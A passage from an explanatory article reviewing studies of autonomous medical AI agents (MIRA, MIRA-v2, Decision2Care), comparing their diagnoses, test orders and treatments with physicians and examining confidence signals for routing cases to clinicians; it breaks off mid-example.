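Hager and colleagues had no human score for the sequential condition. *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, Nature, June 2026) provides one. In that study, ten physicians and an agent called MIRA questioned the same simulated patients, ordered tests and prescribed treatment.

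MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) runs on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes GPT-4o as already outdated, so the results are a better guide to the agent's design than to what the newest models can do.

### Questioning a simulated patient

The 574 cases come from MIMIC-IV and cover eight diagnoses. Four are the abdominal diseases from MIMIC-CDM, with 148 cases of appendicitis, 129 of cholecystitis, 54 of diverticulitis and 52 of pancreatitis. The remaining cases are 90 of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), 49 of urinary tract infection, 29 of pneumonia and 23 of pancreatic cancer.

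MIRA starts with only the patient's main complaint. To learn more, it has to question a second language model that plays the patient. This patient model has the recorded history and a list of home medicines, and is instructed to withhold anything that happened during the hospital stay. It answers open questions in one to three sentences of everyday language and denies any symptom that the history doesn't mention.

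The simulated patient denies any symptom that isn't recorded in the notes. This keeps the model from inventing symptoms, but if the real patient had nausea and the original doctor didn't write it down, the simulated patient will deny having it.

Ferber and colleagues had a human rater compare the patient model's answers to 622 pairs of questions that differed only in wording. The rater found the answers consistent in 99.4% of pairs. An audit of 933 conversations found none in which the patient model gave away the diagnosis too early. It mentioned earlier test results in 31 conversations, including 14 of the 63 about pancreatic cancer.

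Once MIRA has taken the history, it can request the physical examination, any of 246 blood tests, urine and microbiology tests, and 16 types of imaging. It can also prescribe medicines, search a catalogue of 85,257 procedures and admit the patient with a diagnosis. In pancreatic cancer cases, it can read documents from earlier visits, which may already contain a biopsy result. MIRA sends its orders in FHIR, a standard format that hospital systems use to exchange records.

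For each test, the environment returns the earliest result on file. As in MIMIC-CDM, it returns "N/A" or a short message if the hospital never performed the test.

### Instructions that ask for a full work-up

To choose its orders, MIRA has to call a planning tool, which is a separate set of instructions to the model, and then carry out everything in the plan. It calls the tool again after the test results arrive, and once more before it closes the case.

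The planning instructions call for a comprehensive list of laboratory values, including those an emergency department takes routinely, and for antibiotics, painkillers and supportive measures as recommended for each diagnosis. They also recommend the most accurate type of scan, such as chest CT rather than chest X-ray. The sample prescription included to show the model how to write orders happens to combine ceftriaxone and metronidazole, one of the antibiotic regimens in the appendicitis guideline that Ferber and colleagues used for scoring.

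Hager and colleagues, by contrast, told their models to keep treatment advice short. MIRA's prescriptions were far more complete than those of the Llama 2 models, but the different instructions could account for much of that gap. The study doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the stronger model.

### Diagnoses compared with two groups of physicians

The main comparison group had four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years of experience. The other group was more junior overall, with four residents and two specialists. Each group worked through the same 311 cases, with one physician per case. The physicians questioned the same patient model as MIRA and ordered tests through a screen with checkboxes and text fields. Neither MIRA nor the physicians had a list of possible diagnoses.

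A paired comparison uses only the patients whom either MIRA or the physician, but not both, diagnosed correctly. Against the board-certified group, MIRA alone was right for 48 patients and the physician alone for 18. The difference of 30 patients is 9.6 percentage points of accuracy. Against the mixed group, the counts were 64 and 14, a difference of 16.1 points. Neither result is likely to be due to chance. For individual diseases, only MIRA's lead over the mixed group on pancreatitis remained statistically significant after correction for testing eight diseases.

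These counts give the gap between MIRA and the physicians but not how often each was right. To get the totals in the table, we added the patients on whom the two sides differed to those with guideline scores, which seem to cover only patients whom both sides diagnosed correctly. This calculation gives the same total for MIRA with either physician group in all seven diseases, which is good evidence that it is right. There are no guideline scores for pancreatic cancer, where MIRA and the board-certified group were equally accurate.

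| Disease | Patients | MIRA correct | Board-certified physicians correct | Mixed group correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 43 | 43 | 38 | 35 |
| Cholecystitis | 45 | 38 | 36 | 31 |
| Diverticulitis | 44 | 39 | 36 | 34 |
| Pancreatitis | 42 | 40 | 33 | 26 |
| Pneumonia | 26 | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 45 | 41 | 40 | 39 |
| Urinary tract infection | 45 | 34 | 27 | 27 |

MIRA correctly diagnosed 92% of patients with the four abdominal diseases, compared with 82% for the board-certified physicians and 72% for the mixed group. The doctors in Hager and colleagues' study averaged 89% on the same diseases with the complete file. The comparison is loose because the doctors, patients and scoring all differed, but it suggests that doctors also lose accuracy when they have to request information through a program. The format of the task may therefore explain part of the fall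 in accuracy that earlier studies found in models.

The physician scores also depend on only four doctors, who shared the 311 cases, about 78 each. One doctor who disliked the interface or worked quickly could lower the whole group's score. The statistical test doesn't account for this because it treats every case as independent.

A language model judge graded the diagnoses fairly leniently. For example, its instructions count "choledocholithiasis with possible cholecystitis" as a correct diagnosis of cholecystitis. A board-certified physician graded a sample of the same answers and agreed with the judge on 96.5% of them, and the judge's errors didn't favour MIRA.

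### Two ways to compare orders with the record

Ferber and colleagues compared test orders with recorded care rather than with guidelines. Their first measure is coverage, the share of the recorded tests that MIRA or the physician requested. An agent could score 100% by ordering every test on the menu, so they added a measure that also penalises extra tests. It is based on the Tversky index, a way of measuring the overlap between two sets:

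*distance = 1 − shared ÷ (shared + α × missed + β × extra)*

"Shared" is the number of recorded items that the agent also ordered, "missed" is the number it left out, and "extra" is the number it ordered that are not in the record. A distance of 0 means the orders match the record exactly, and 1 means they have nothing in common. The weights α and β set the penalties for missed and extra items. According to the peer review file for *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, an extra procedure has twice the weight of a missed one.

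Suppose the record contains ten blood tests, and the same ratio applies, with α = 1 and β = 2. An agent that orders five of the ten and nothing else has a coverage of 50% and a distance of 1 − 5 ÷ (5 + 5 + 0) = 0.50. An agent that orders eight of the ten plus four others has a higher coverage, 80%, but a slightly worse distance, 1 − 8 ÷ (8 + 2 + 8) = 0.56.

Both measures treat the record as the right answer, although Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that it shows only one of several valid work-ups and that some recorded blood tests are just part of routine panels. The record can also lack a reasonable test. In their published example of a patient with pneumonia, MIRA requested C-reactive protein and received "N/A" because the hospital hadn't measured it. The request counts as an extra test in this evaluation, but the same test earned credit on Hager and colleagues' guideline checklist for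 abdominal pain.

### More blood tests but fewer scans

In the simulation, MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood tests that the patients' own doctors had ordered, compared with 28.3% for the board-certified physicians and 34.6% for the mixed group, according to the peer review file.

The table compares MIRA with the board-certified physicians, patient by patient. The remaining patients out of 311 were ties.

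| Type of test | Missed less of the record: MIRA | Missed less of the record: physicians | Ordered less beyond the record: MIRA | Ordered less beyond the record: physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 275 | 29 | 106 | 186 |
| Imaging | 22 | 45 | 130 | 22 |
| Microbiology | 26 | 35 | 48 | 20 |

For a typical patient, the board-certified physicians missed seven more recorded blood tests than MIRA did. The study counts each value as a separate test, and a complete blood count alone produces about nine. A doctor who orders only haemoglobin, white cells and platelets has the three most useful values but still misses about six tests. So MIRA's higher coverage doesn't show that it ordered more of the tests that could change the diagnosis.

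The pattern reversed for imaging, where MIRA ordered fewer scans beyond the record than the physicians did but missed recorded scans more often. The difference was clearest in pancreatitis. The board-certified physicians matched the recorded imaging for ten patients for whom MIRA didn't, and there were no patients for whom only MIRA matched it. Pancreatitis depends less on imaging than the other abdominal diseases do, although doctors may still need a scan to find gallstones or complications.

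Microbiology was a weak point for both. For the median patient, MIRA and the physicians each missed every recorded microbiology test.

MIRA requested a physical examination for 36 patients for whom the board-certified physician didn't, and the physician requested one for 7 patients for whom MIRA didn't. Experienced doctors would be unlikely to diagnose abdominal pain in a real emergency department without examining the patient. At least some of these omissions must come from working at a screen, where an examination is one more item to request. When a model skips a step, the simulated setting may likewise be part of the reason.

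MIRA also had to order procedures. In appendicitis, its requests matched all 37 recorded procedures, while those of the board-certified physicians matched 27. In cholecystitis, MIRA matched 39 of 49 and the physicians matched 29. MIRA did worst on diverticulitis, where it requested none of the three recorded procedures and the physicians requested all three. Three procedures are too few to support a conclusion, although the Llama 2 models also tended to omit surgery for severe diverticulitis.

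Unlike Hager and colleagues, Ferber and colleagues also checked for unnecessary procedures. In appendicitis and cholecystitis, about nine out of ten procedures MIRA requested were in the record. In pancreatitis only half were, about the same share as for the board-certified physicians.

### How a model judge scored guideline adherence

Ferber and colleagues measured guideline adherence only for treatment, mainly medicines and fluids. A score of 90% therefore does not reflect whether MIRA ordered the tests that a guideline recommends.

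The researchers extracted treatment recommendations by hand from one published source per disease. A language model acting as judge then received these recommendations, the patient's diagnosis and the complete list of prescriptions. For each treatment category, such as antibiotics or painkillers, it wrote a short justification and decided whether the prescription followed the recommendations. Leaving out a recommended treatment counted as non-adherence. In pancreatitis, where guidelines reserve antibiotics for infection, the judge could also mark the absence of antibiotics as correct.

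The judge didn't receive the patient's allergies or kidney function. When a recommendation depended on details it lacked, its instructions were to accept any drug the guideline mentions as an option. It could therefore approve an antibiotic that would be unsafe for that patient.

The summaries vary in quality. The appendicitis summary comes from Di Saverio and colleagues and describes several antibiotic regimens in detail, but covers pain relief in a single word. The diverticulitis summary draws on an American guideline, yet recommends metamizole, a painkiller common in Germany but not approved in the United States, where the patients were treated. The summary for urinary tract infections draws on a teaching article rather than a guideline.

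A board-certified physician repeated 256 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 242 (94.5%). Agreement was lowest for antibiotics, at 87 of 96. Because the judge and MIRA both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a referee suspected that the judge might prefer MIRA's style. In 54 paired decisions, the judge disagreed with the physician once about MIRA's prescriptions and three times about the doctors'. The sample is too small to rule out a slight bias, but a slight bias couldn't explain the gap in the results. The check tests only whether the judge applied the summaries correctly, not whether the summaries are a good standard.

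### Which treatments MIRA and the physicians prescribed

Among the 210 patients in the comparison with board-certified physicians, MIRA followed an average of 81% of the recommendations per patient, and the physicians followed 46%. The mixed group averaged 44%, and MIRA averaged 80% on the same patients. The table shows the percentage of patients whose treatment followed the summary, first for MIRA and then for the board-certified physicians.

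| Disease (patients) | Pain relief | Antibiotics | Intravenous fluids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis (38) | 92 / 24 | 55 / 13 | not scored |
| Cholecystitis (34) | 100 / 50 | 71 / 82 | 53 / 41 |
| Diverticulitis (33) | 91 / 27 | 91 / 85 | not scored |
| Pancreatitis (32) | 97 / 53 | 97 / 100 | 97 / 53 |
| Pneumonia (12) | 92 / 8 | 100 / 67 | not scored |
| Pulmonary embolism (38) | 53 / 24 | not scored | not scored |
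| Urinary tract infection (23) | not scored | 78 / 22 | not scored |

For pulmonary embolism, the most important treatment is an anticoagulant, which stops the clot from growing. MIRA prescribed a suitable one for 97% of patients, compared with 87% for the physicians. For pancreatitis, MIRA followed the advice on nutrition for 62% of patients, compared with 44% for the physicians.

Pain relief accounts for nearly two-thirds of MIRA's net lead over the board-certified doctors. These doctors ordered no painkillers for three out of four patients with appendicitis, which probably doesn't reflect how they treat real patients. They may have expected the ward to handle pain relief, or seen little point in ordering it for a simulated patient. MIRA had instructions to include painkillers.

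The physicians were even less thorough about medicines that patients already took at home. MIRA documented 95% of these, compared with 12.5% for the board-certified group and 18% for the mixed group, even with full credit for an order such as "continue home medications". Ferber and colleagues attribute this to the way emergency doctors usually work, treating the urgent problem first and leaving the full medication list for later. That explanation also fits the missing painkillers, but it fits the missing antibiotics for urinary tract infection less well, since those are the main treatment.

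MIRA ordered a suitable antibiotic for only about half of its patients with appendicitis, and intravenous fluids for only about half of those with cholecystitis. It did worse than the board-certified physicians on antibiotics for cholecystitis, but the difference was four patients and could easily be due to chance. The low figure for pain relief in pulmonary embolism is less worrying, because the summary recommends sedation or opioids for this condition only if necessary.

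MIRA scored 55% for antibiotics in appendicitis, about twice the best Llama 2 score, even though MIRA had to name a suitable drug. But it still often left out a routine treatment, despite instructions to write complete prescriptions.

Longer prescription lists also create more opportunities for duplicates. About 4.6% of MIRA's medication entries duplicated another treatment, compared with 6.8% for the board-certified physicians and 0.7% for the mixed group. In one case, MIRA prescribed the anti-nausea drug ondansetron twice. In another, it correctly started two anticoagulants together but didn't specify when to stop one of them.

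### Patients who mislead the agent

Ferber and colleagues tested whether a patient's manner could distort the diagnosis by changing the patient model's instructions in six ways and rerunning 80 cases, ten for each disease. With the original instructions, MIRA diagnosed 94% of these patients correctly.

| Change to the patient | Accuracy | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after |
|---|---|---|---|
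| States a different sex | 84% | 9 | 1 |
| Insists on being healthy | 86% | 8 | 2 |
| Mentions a friend with similar symptoms and cancer | 88% | 7 | 2 |
| Speaks only French | 88% | 6 | 1 |
| Speaks only German | 89% | 7 | 3 |
| Is very anxious | 92% | 4 | 3 |

Accuracy fell in all six scenarios. In cholecystitis, the story about a friend with cancer reduced the number of correct diagnoses from ten to six. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Ferber and colleagues concluded in their replies to the referees that performance remained stable. But with 80 patients, the study could easily miss a real drop of 5 or even 10 points.

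Chance could also explain the pattern. All six scenarios are compared with the same baseline run, so an unusually good baseline would make every change look harmful. MIRA's accuracy in the larger comparison with physicians was about 88%, close to most of the scores in the table. Running the unchanged cases several times would show how much MIRA's diagnoses vary without any misleading behaviour.

The patients in MIMIC-IV had all been admitted, so the researchers couldn't use the main dataset to test whether MIRA would send anyone home. They wrote 80 more cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, modelled on real ones, to test this. MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed a hospital bed. It also admitted 9 of the 42 who could safely have gone home, which is less dangerous than sending home a patient who needs a bed but would fill beds unnecessarily.

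### What the referees questioned

Nature published the referees' reports with the article. The referees' main complaints were about fairness to the physicians. The first version of the article compared MIRA only with the mixed group, and one referee pointed out that no one in that group was certified in emergency medicine. Ferber and colleagues explained that Germany has no such certificate and recruited the board-certified group in response. They also softened their claims that MIRA surpassed human doctors.

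The same referee argued that the original score for medicines taken at home "measures compliance with a system prompt, not clinical competence." Ferber and colleagues then gave the physicians credit for general orders and presented the result as a measure of documentation. The objection also applies to the guideline scores for pain relief, which they still counted.

Commenting on the number of blood tests, another referee wrote that an agent that becomes more accurate merely by ordering more tests "is just expensive." Ferber and colleagues replied that MIRA still ordered fewer blood tests than the hospital had, and that the increase involved cheap tests rather than scans. The imaging results support this reply, but the reply does not settle whether the additional blood tests made MIRA more accurate. The researchers could have tested this by limiting MIRA to the number of tests the physicians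 ordered.

The use of "N/A" for missing tests was also criticized as unrealistic. Ferber and colleagues defended it as a safeguard, since the alternative is to have a model invent a plausible result for a patient who may take more than twenty medicines. Like Hager and colleagues, they also noted that equipment is sometimes unavailable in real hospitals. An invented result could mislead the agent, but unlike a broken machine, "N/A" can hint that the hospital's doctors didn't suspect the disease.

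One referee suggested that a clinician could play the record and supply realistic delays and results. Ferber and colleagues considered this a separate study. They also declined to survey the physicians about how realistic the simulation felt, because too much time had passed, and argued that the physicians had implicitly shown it was realistic by completing the cases successfully. That argument is weak, particularly because many physicians skipped examinations and painkillers that they would be unlikely to skip at work.

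A referee also objected that Ferber and colleagues had removed patients with ambiguous diagnoses. The researchers denied this, saying they had excluded only 26 of 600 manually reviewed cases, all because essential evidence was missing. Before that review, however, they had selected patients by both the emergency department's diagnosis and the discharge diagnosis, to exclude people admitted with a completely different working diagnosis. Patients whom the emergency doctors had misdiagnosed were therefore less likely to enter the dataset, though a second opinion would help them most.

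The simulated patients may also be too helpful. Their answers come from a discharge summary, which a doctor wrote after the diagnosis was known, so their story may be clearer than the one a real patient tells on arrival. To address this concern, the researchers analysed 1,344 statements from 80 conversations and found that fewer than half in each disease were relevant to the diagnosis. The patient model therefore doesn't report only useful symptoms, but its account may still be too clear, since a clear history can also include irrelevant details.

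Finally, GPT-4o may have been trained on MIMIC-IV, which could have given it an advantage over the physicians. OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data, and Ferber and colleagues agreed to acknowledge the possibility. Cases from a hospital whose records have never been shared would be a better test.

The referees were satisfied after several rounds of revision, though one still considered the reliance on past records from a single hospital an inherent limitation. The cancer pathologist Jorge Reis-Filho praised the work in a comment that OncoDaily reproduced and said the next step was prospective clinical validation, which means testing on new patients as they arrive. Jakob Kather, who led the research group, compares such agents to an aircraft's autopilot in an account by his institute, the EKFZ for Digital Health in Dresden. He thinks they can take over routine tasks to relieve medical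 staff, a more modest role than the word "autonomous" in the article's title suggests.

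## Agents run inside the hospital, and how to detect insufficient evidence

MIRA ran on GPT-4o, a cloud model, so a hospital that used it on real patients would have to send their data to outside servers. *System 1 agents* (2026) lists this as an obstacle to using such agents in clinics because it conflicts with data protection rules and hospital policy. Running a model on the hospital's own servers avoids the problem, but the paper's second obstacle is that local models are smaller and tend to be less reliable.

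Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) give further reasons for local agents in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*. A hospital that runs its own model can audit it and decide when to change the version, which matters because an update could change the model's diagnoses without warning.

The hardware needed to run a model locally varies widely. According to *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device Large Language Models for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-20b runs on a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory, while the larger gpt-oss-120b needs 80 GB. Zhang and colleagues used data-centre processors for some of their models, so running models locally isn't always cheap.

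### From MIRA to MIRA-v2

Zhang and colleagues adapted the agent and simulated patients from *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*. They removed the 23 pancreatic cancer cases, partly because that diagnosis depends heavily on images that a text-only agent can't see. They call the remaining 551 cases, which cover seven diseases, MIRA-v2. Bao and colleagues also use that name for the agent.

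The agent has much the same tools as MIRA but must finish within ten turns. Zhang and colleagues also removed the planning tool, which called for comprehensive laboratory tests, to save space in the context of local models. The new agent plans as it goes, and each result influences its next request.

Four downloadable models came close to the cloud model GPT-5.2, which diagnosed 90.7% of the patients correctly. Qwen-3.5 reached 90.0%, GLM-5 89.7%, GLM-4.5-Air 88.4% and GPT-OSS 85.3%. Each figure comes from the model's best temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, so the scores are slightly inflated. On the 2,400 MIMIC-CDM patients, Qwen-3.5 reached 83.8%, compared with 70.5% for the best earlier open model on the public leaderboard.

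The agent could consult a second model for criticism of its proposed diagnosis before submitting an answer, but this didn't help. GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy with this critic was 87.1%.

Zhang and colleagues' main results cover the diagnoses but not how often the agent examined the patient, measured lipase or ordered the recommended scan.

### Agreement among five work-ups

To decide which diagnoses a clinician should check, Zhang and colleagues ran the whole work-up five times for each patient and measured how similar the five final diagnoses were. A small language model, called a sentence encoder, converts each diagnosis into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program then compares every pair. Five diagnoses make ten pairs, so

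*agreement = sum of the ten pairwise similarities ÷ 10*

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. It is 1 for identical texts and lower for texts that differ in meaning. The program limits the final average to between 0 and 1.

Suppose the five work-ups of one patient end in "acute pancreatitis" four times and "acute cholecystitis" once, and the encoder gives those two phrases a similarity of 0.5. Of the ten pairs of diagnoses, six are identical and four are mixed, so the agreement is (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.80. This is below a threshold of 0.90, so the patient goes to a clinician.

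Suppose three runs end in "acute pancreatitis" and two in "gallstone pancreatitis", and the two diagnoses have a similarity of 0.8. The agreement is (4 × 1 + 6 × 0.8) ÷ 10 = 0.88, so this patient also goes to a clinician, even though every run named pancreatitis. The score partly measures wording, and the right threshold may depend on the encoder. At a threshold of 0.85, one encoder accepted 73.9% of patients and another 62.6%.

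Zhang and colleagues used GLM-4.5-Air for the main test. At a threshold of 0.90, they accepted the diagnoses for 272 of the 551 patients without review, and three of those diagnoses were wrong. They sent the other 279 diagnoses to a simulated review. Of these, 49 were wrong and 230 were correct, so a clinician would check nearly five correct diagnoses for every wrong one.

Another measure of a confidence signal is the AUC, the chance that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen correct diagnosis than for a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. Agreement across five runs had an AUC of 0.860, compared with 0.747 for the probability the model assigned to the words of its diagnosis. Bao and colleagues repeated the agreement test with three other models, whose accuracy on 546 admissions ranged from 86.1% to 91.7%, and obtained AUCs of 0.827 to 0.870.

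The main drawback is cost, since five runs used about five times as many tokens as one. Fewer runs save money but let more errors through. At the same threshold, three runs left seven errors among the accepted patients, while ten runs left one.

### Why five runs can skip the same test

Zhang and colleagues made the patient model unreliable by removing the complaint and history from its instructions, so it had to invent them. The share of patients diagnosed correctly fell from 90.6% to 70.2%, and agreement also fell sharply. For pneumonia, the diagnosing model's word probabilities rose even as its accuracy fell.

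But an invented story can differ between runs, which can make the five diagnoses differ, whereas a test the model never requests is missing from every run.

In the earlier invented case, a patient has upper abdominal pain, known gallstones and a lipase of 1,840. The model requests an examination, a blood count and an ultrasound, finds gallstones and signs of inflammation, and diagnoses cholecystitis. If it tends to skip lipase when the history mentions gallstones, all five runs may follow the same path. The agreement is then 1.0, and the program accepts a wrong diagnosis even though the decisive lipase result was on file. The agreement formula does not take into account which tests the model requested.

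The five runs share a model, instructions and a patient history, so they aren't independent. Zhang and colleagues' main analysis also used a temperature of only 0.01, at which a model almost always chooses its most probable next word. Agreement between the runs remained useful at higher temperatures, but more variation in wording doesn't necessarily change a model's test-ordering habits.

The agent did repeat some wrong diagnoses on published case reports. In one, it diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, when the patient had an overactive parathyroid gland. Both conditions can raise blood calcium. Zhang and colleagues attribute such errors to premature closure, in which the model settles on a familiar explanation without prioritizing the evidence that would rule it out.

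Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of missing information more directly in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*. They gave a small model the preoperative files of 181 patients with liver cancer and asked which type each had. When they removed the scans, or only the radiologists' conclusions, the model gave some patients the same wrong diagnosis in repeated runs. The evidence was missing because the researchers removed it, and the model couldn't order tests here, but the result shows that repeated runs can agree even when evidence is missing.

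Variation between runs can be a sign that evidence is missing. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, the agent correctly diagnosed a urinary tract infection without a urine test result, but its answers varied across the runs. It is unknown how often five runs agree after skipping a necessary test. The researchers could estimate this by checking the request logs of the 272 accepted patients against a guideline checklist.

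### Reading the evidence without the diagnosis

Qiu and colleagues propose judging the evidence from a single work-up. Their doctor model is Qwen3.5-4B, which runs on a desktop machine. When it is ready to submit a diagnosis, the same model makes a separate pass as a "reader" of the history, examination, laboratory results and imaging it collected as the doctor. The program hides the proposed diagnosis and the reasoning behind it from the reader, so that a persuasive explanation can't influence the result.

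The reader therefore judges whether the evidence is sufficient for *a* diagnosis, rather than whether it supports the doctor model's diagnosis. The program reads the probability the reader assigns to each of five levels, from "Not sufficient at all" to "Fully sufficient", instead of having it write out an answer. The program also corrects for any general preference the reader has for certain levels, which it measures by asking the same question about three texts with no medical content.

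The levels count as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the score is their average weighted by the corrected probabilities. For example, probabilities of 2%, 3%, 10%, 35% and 50% give a score of 0.0075 + 0.05 + 0.2625 + 0.5 = 0.82.

Asking the model to state a probability worked less well because it gave 1.0 or 0.95 for more than 60% of patients. A threshold set to accept half of the patients therefore fell within a large group who had the same probability. The weighted score gave each of the 551 patients a different value.

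### One reading compared with five work-ups

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on the 551 MIRA-v2 patients and 599 patients from CDM, their name for the MIMIC-CDM cases. In a single run, the small doctor model correctly diagnosed 84.0% of the MIRA-v2 patients and 81.5% of the CDM patients. The same model also graded its own diagnoses, which could have inflated these figures, but a separate cloud model agreed with its grading for 99.5% of the MIRA-v2 patients and 96 of 100 sampled CDM patients.

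The table compares the two signals. The accepted half consists of the patients with the highest scores.

| Measure | Evidence sufficiency, one work-up | Five-run agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses in the accepted half, MIRA-v2 | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Correct diagnoses in the accepted half, CDM | 96.7% | 99.0% |
| Share of MIRA-v2 patients accepted when at least 98% must be correct | 59.5% | 61.3% |
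| Work-ups per correctly accepted MIRA-v2 patient, same requirement | 1.71 | 8.30 |

On the MIRA-v2 patients, the single reading matched five-run agreement with about 80% less computing. It left 3 of the doctor model's 88 errors in the accepted half. A complete consultation took about 237 seconds when run alone, and the final reading added about 0.7 seconds of server time per patient.

Each method accepted diagnoses for half of the 300 CDM patients. Ten of the accepted diagnoses were wrong with the single reading, compared with three with five-run agreement. Part of that advantage comes from better diagnoses rather than better ranking. The five-run method submits a consensus diagnosis, so four correct runs can overrule one wrong run, whereas the single-reading method can only accept or defer the diagnosis from one run.

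One patient with cholecystitis illustrates the difference. The ultrasound showed gallstones and a little fluid around the gallbladder, but no thickened wall and no Murphy's sign. The doctor model diagnosed biliary colic in the first run and acute cholecystitis in the other four. The reader gave the first run a high score of 0.853 because the evidence was there and the doctor model had misinterpreted it. The first answer might also have counted as correct under Hager and colleagues' more generous scoring.

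Qiu and colleagues suggest that a hospital test the method on its own past cases before using it. The hospital uses the single reading only if at least 95% of the accepted diagnoses are correct after allowing for sampling error. If that fails, it tries five-run agreement, and if that also fails, clinicians review every patient. They simulated this procedure 200 times with different selections of past cases. The single reading passed in 98% of simulations for MIRA-v2 but only 17.5% for CDM, where most simulations moved on to five runs. On published cases from many specialties, neither method passed even when they lowered the requirement to 90%.

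A high score may also partly reflect a disease that is easy to diagnose. The doctor model was correct for 95.8% of CDM patients who had appendicitis, compared with 70% to 73% for the other three diseases, so a method that accepted mostly appendicitis cases would already look good. In the liver cancer test with complete files, every patient in the accepted half had the more common of the two cancers. Comparing patients within each disease would show how much the score adds beyond separating easy diseases from hard ones.

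Qiu and colleagues checked the reader's score against the correctness of the diagnosis, not against a list of necessary tests, so it isn't a measure of guideline adherence either. They recorded a score after every new result, about 15 times per MIRA-v2 patient. A more direct check would be to remove the lipase result from completed pancreatitis work-ups and see whether the score fell. If it didn't, the reader would probably miss the same omission in practice.

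### Work-ups cut off after ten rounds

The program cut off the 4-billion-parameter doctor model's work-up at the ten-round limit in 13.97% of MIRA-v2 cases (77 patients) and 6.51% of CDM cases (39 patients). In all other cases, the model submitted a diagnosis itself. Qiu and colleagues included the cut-off cases in the accuracy figures.

The model can make several requests in one round, so ten rounds don't mean ten tests. The program also required at least three exchanges with the patient and two requests for laboratory tests or imaging before it accepted a diagnosis. This prevents the model from diagnosing on the history alone, but two blood tests satisfy the test requirement, so the model can still skip the examination or the decisive scan.

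A cut-off is almost the opposite of a premature diagnosis, because the model was still working when it ran out of rounds. It might have needed more evidence, or used its rounds on unhelpful questions or treatment. The doctor model used the prescription tool in 93% of MIRA-v2 cases and 95% of CDM cases, although the researchers scored only the diagnosis. Rerunning the cut-off cases with twice as many rounds would show whether the limit had prevented correct diagnoses.

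How often a run is cut off at the limit also depends on the model. On 274 published cases from many specialties, the program cut off the 4-billion-parameter model in 5.8% of cases, a 27-billion-parameter model in none, and the cloud model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 3.6%, so a more accurate model doesn't always finish sooner.

### Gaps left by the model and gaps in the record

Evidence can be insufficient because the model didn't request a useful result that was in the record, despite having time to, or because the hospital never performed the test. Only the first is the model's fault. The reader sees only the evidence collected, so the score can be equally low in both cases. Telling them apart requires the request log and the complete record.

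A case of central nervous system tuberculosis shows why it helps to inspect each run. The fluid around the patient's brain and spinal cord tested positive for tuberculosis. Three of five runs obtained this result, but each gave a different wrong diagnosis. The other two never requested the test and diagnosed a stroke. The record contained the answer, so the model made an error in all five runs, but only two failed at test ordering.

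Zhang and colleagues report that urine test information was missing in the urinary infection case. If the hospital had no result on file, the model couldn't have obtained one, and its varying diagnoses reasonably reflected doubt. Another patient had early appendicitis with typical symptoms but a normal CT scan. The evidence in that case was available but ambiguous, so a lower confidence score was appropriate even though the diagnosis was correct.

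The environments also give the model little chance to report that the evidence is insufficient. MIRA-v2 requires a single diagnosis at the end of each work-up. In the liver cancer test, Qiu and colleagues removed an instruction that had allowed the model to report insufficient information. A wrong answer after a gap in the record is therefore partly due to the design, but expressing high confidence in that answer is still the model's error.

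The two kinds of gap also need different responses. If the result is on file, the program could send the model back to request it, but if it isn't, a clinician has to decide whether to order the test. Qiu and colleagues' procedure sends every low-scoring patient to a clinician, which is safe in both cases but leaves the clinician to find omissions that the model could have corrected.

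## Decision2Care: test ordering by explicit probabilities

Decision2Care, an agent that Bao and colleagues presented in November 2026, turns every possible order into a question with fixed answers and stores the probability of each answer. A program with fixed rules then places the orders. A reviewer can look up whether a skipped lipase test had a probability of 0.48 or 0.02. By contrast, an ordinary request log shows which tests an agent skipped, but not whether it nearly ordered them or never considered them.

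### How the agent orders a test

Most of the results come from Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI announced in September 2026. As AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* explains, Jev takes a description of a situation and a set of typed questions, and returns values and probabilities instead of free text. Decision2Care uses two types of question. A "Choice" lists several named options, and Jev gives them probabilities that add up to 1. A "Noul" is a yes/no question that Jev answers with the probability that a statement is true.

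A work-up runs as follows:

1. The model receives the history of present illness and the patient's sex. A Choice covers the possible next steps: physical examination, vital signs, laboratory tests, imaging, a review of home medicines, or the final diagnosis. The program carries out the most probable one.
2. For an examination, the model answers a yes/no question about each body system. The program retrieves the findings for every system that reaches 0.5.
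3. For laboratory tests, a Choice ranks groups of tests, and yes/no questions then cover the tests in a group. The program orders those that reach 0.5, up to a limit of 12 panels or 40 single items.
4. For imaging, a Choice covers the available scans and the option of no further imaging. The 0.5 rule doesn't apply here, because the program takes the most probable option.
5. The program adds the results to the patient's file and returns to the first step. The work-up ends when the final diagnosis is the most probable next step, when no other step is left, or after 30 actions.
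6. For the diagnosis, the model works down ICD-10-CM, a standard catalogue of diagnosis codes, from broad chapters to a single code.

The model answers an average of 233 questions per patient. One question, repeated in every round, is whether the findings are sufficient for a confident diagnosis. The program stores the answer but doesn't act on it, so the agent can stop even when the model rates the findings as insufficient.

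### A blood clot after gallbladder surgery

In Bao and colleagues' main example, a patient has pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after having their gallbladder removed. The cause is a pulmonary embolism. After each action, the researchers asked the model for the probability of each of the study's 12 diseases and of "other".

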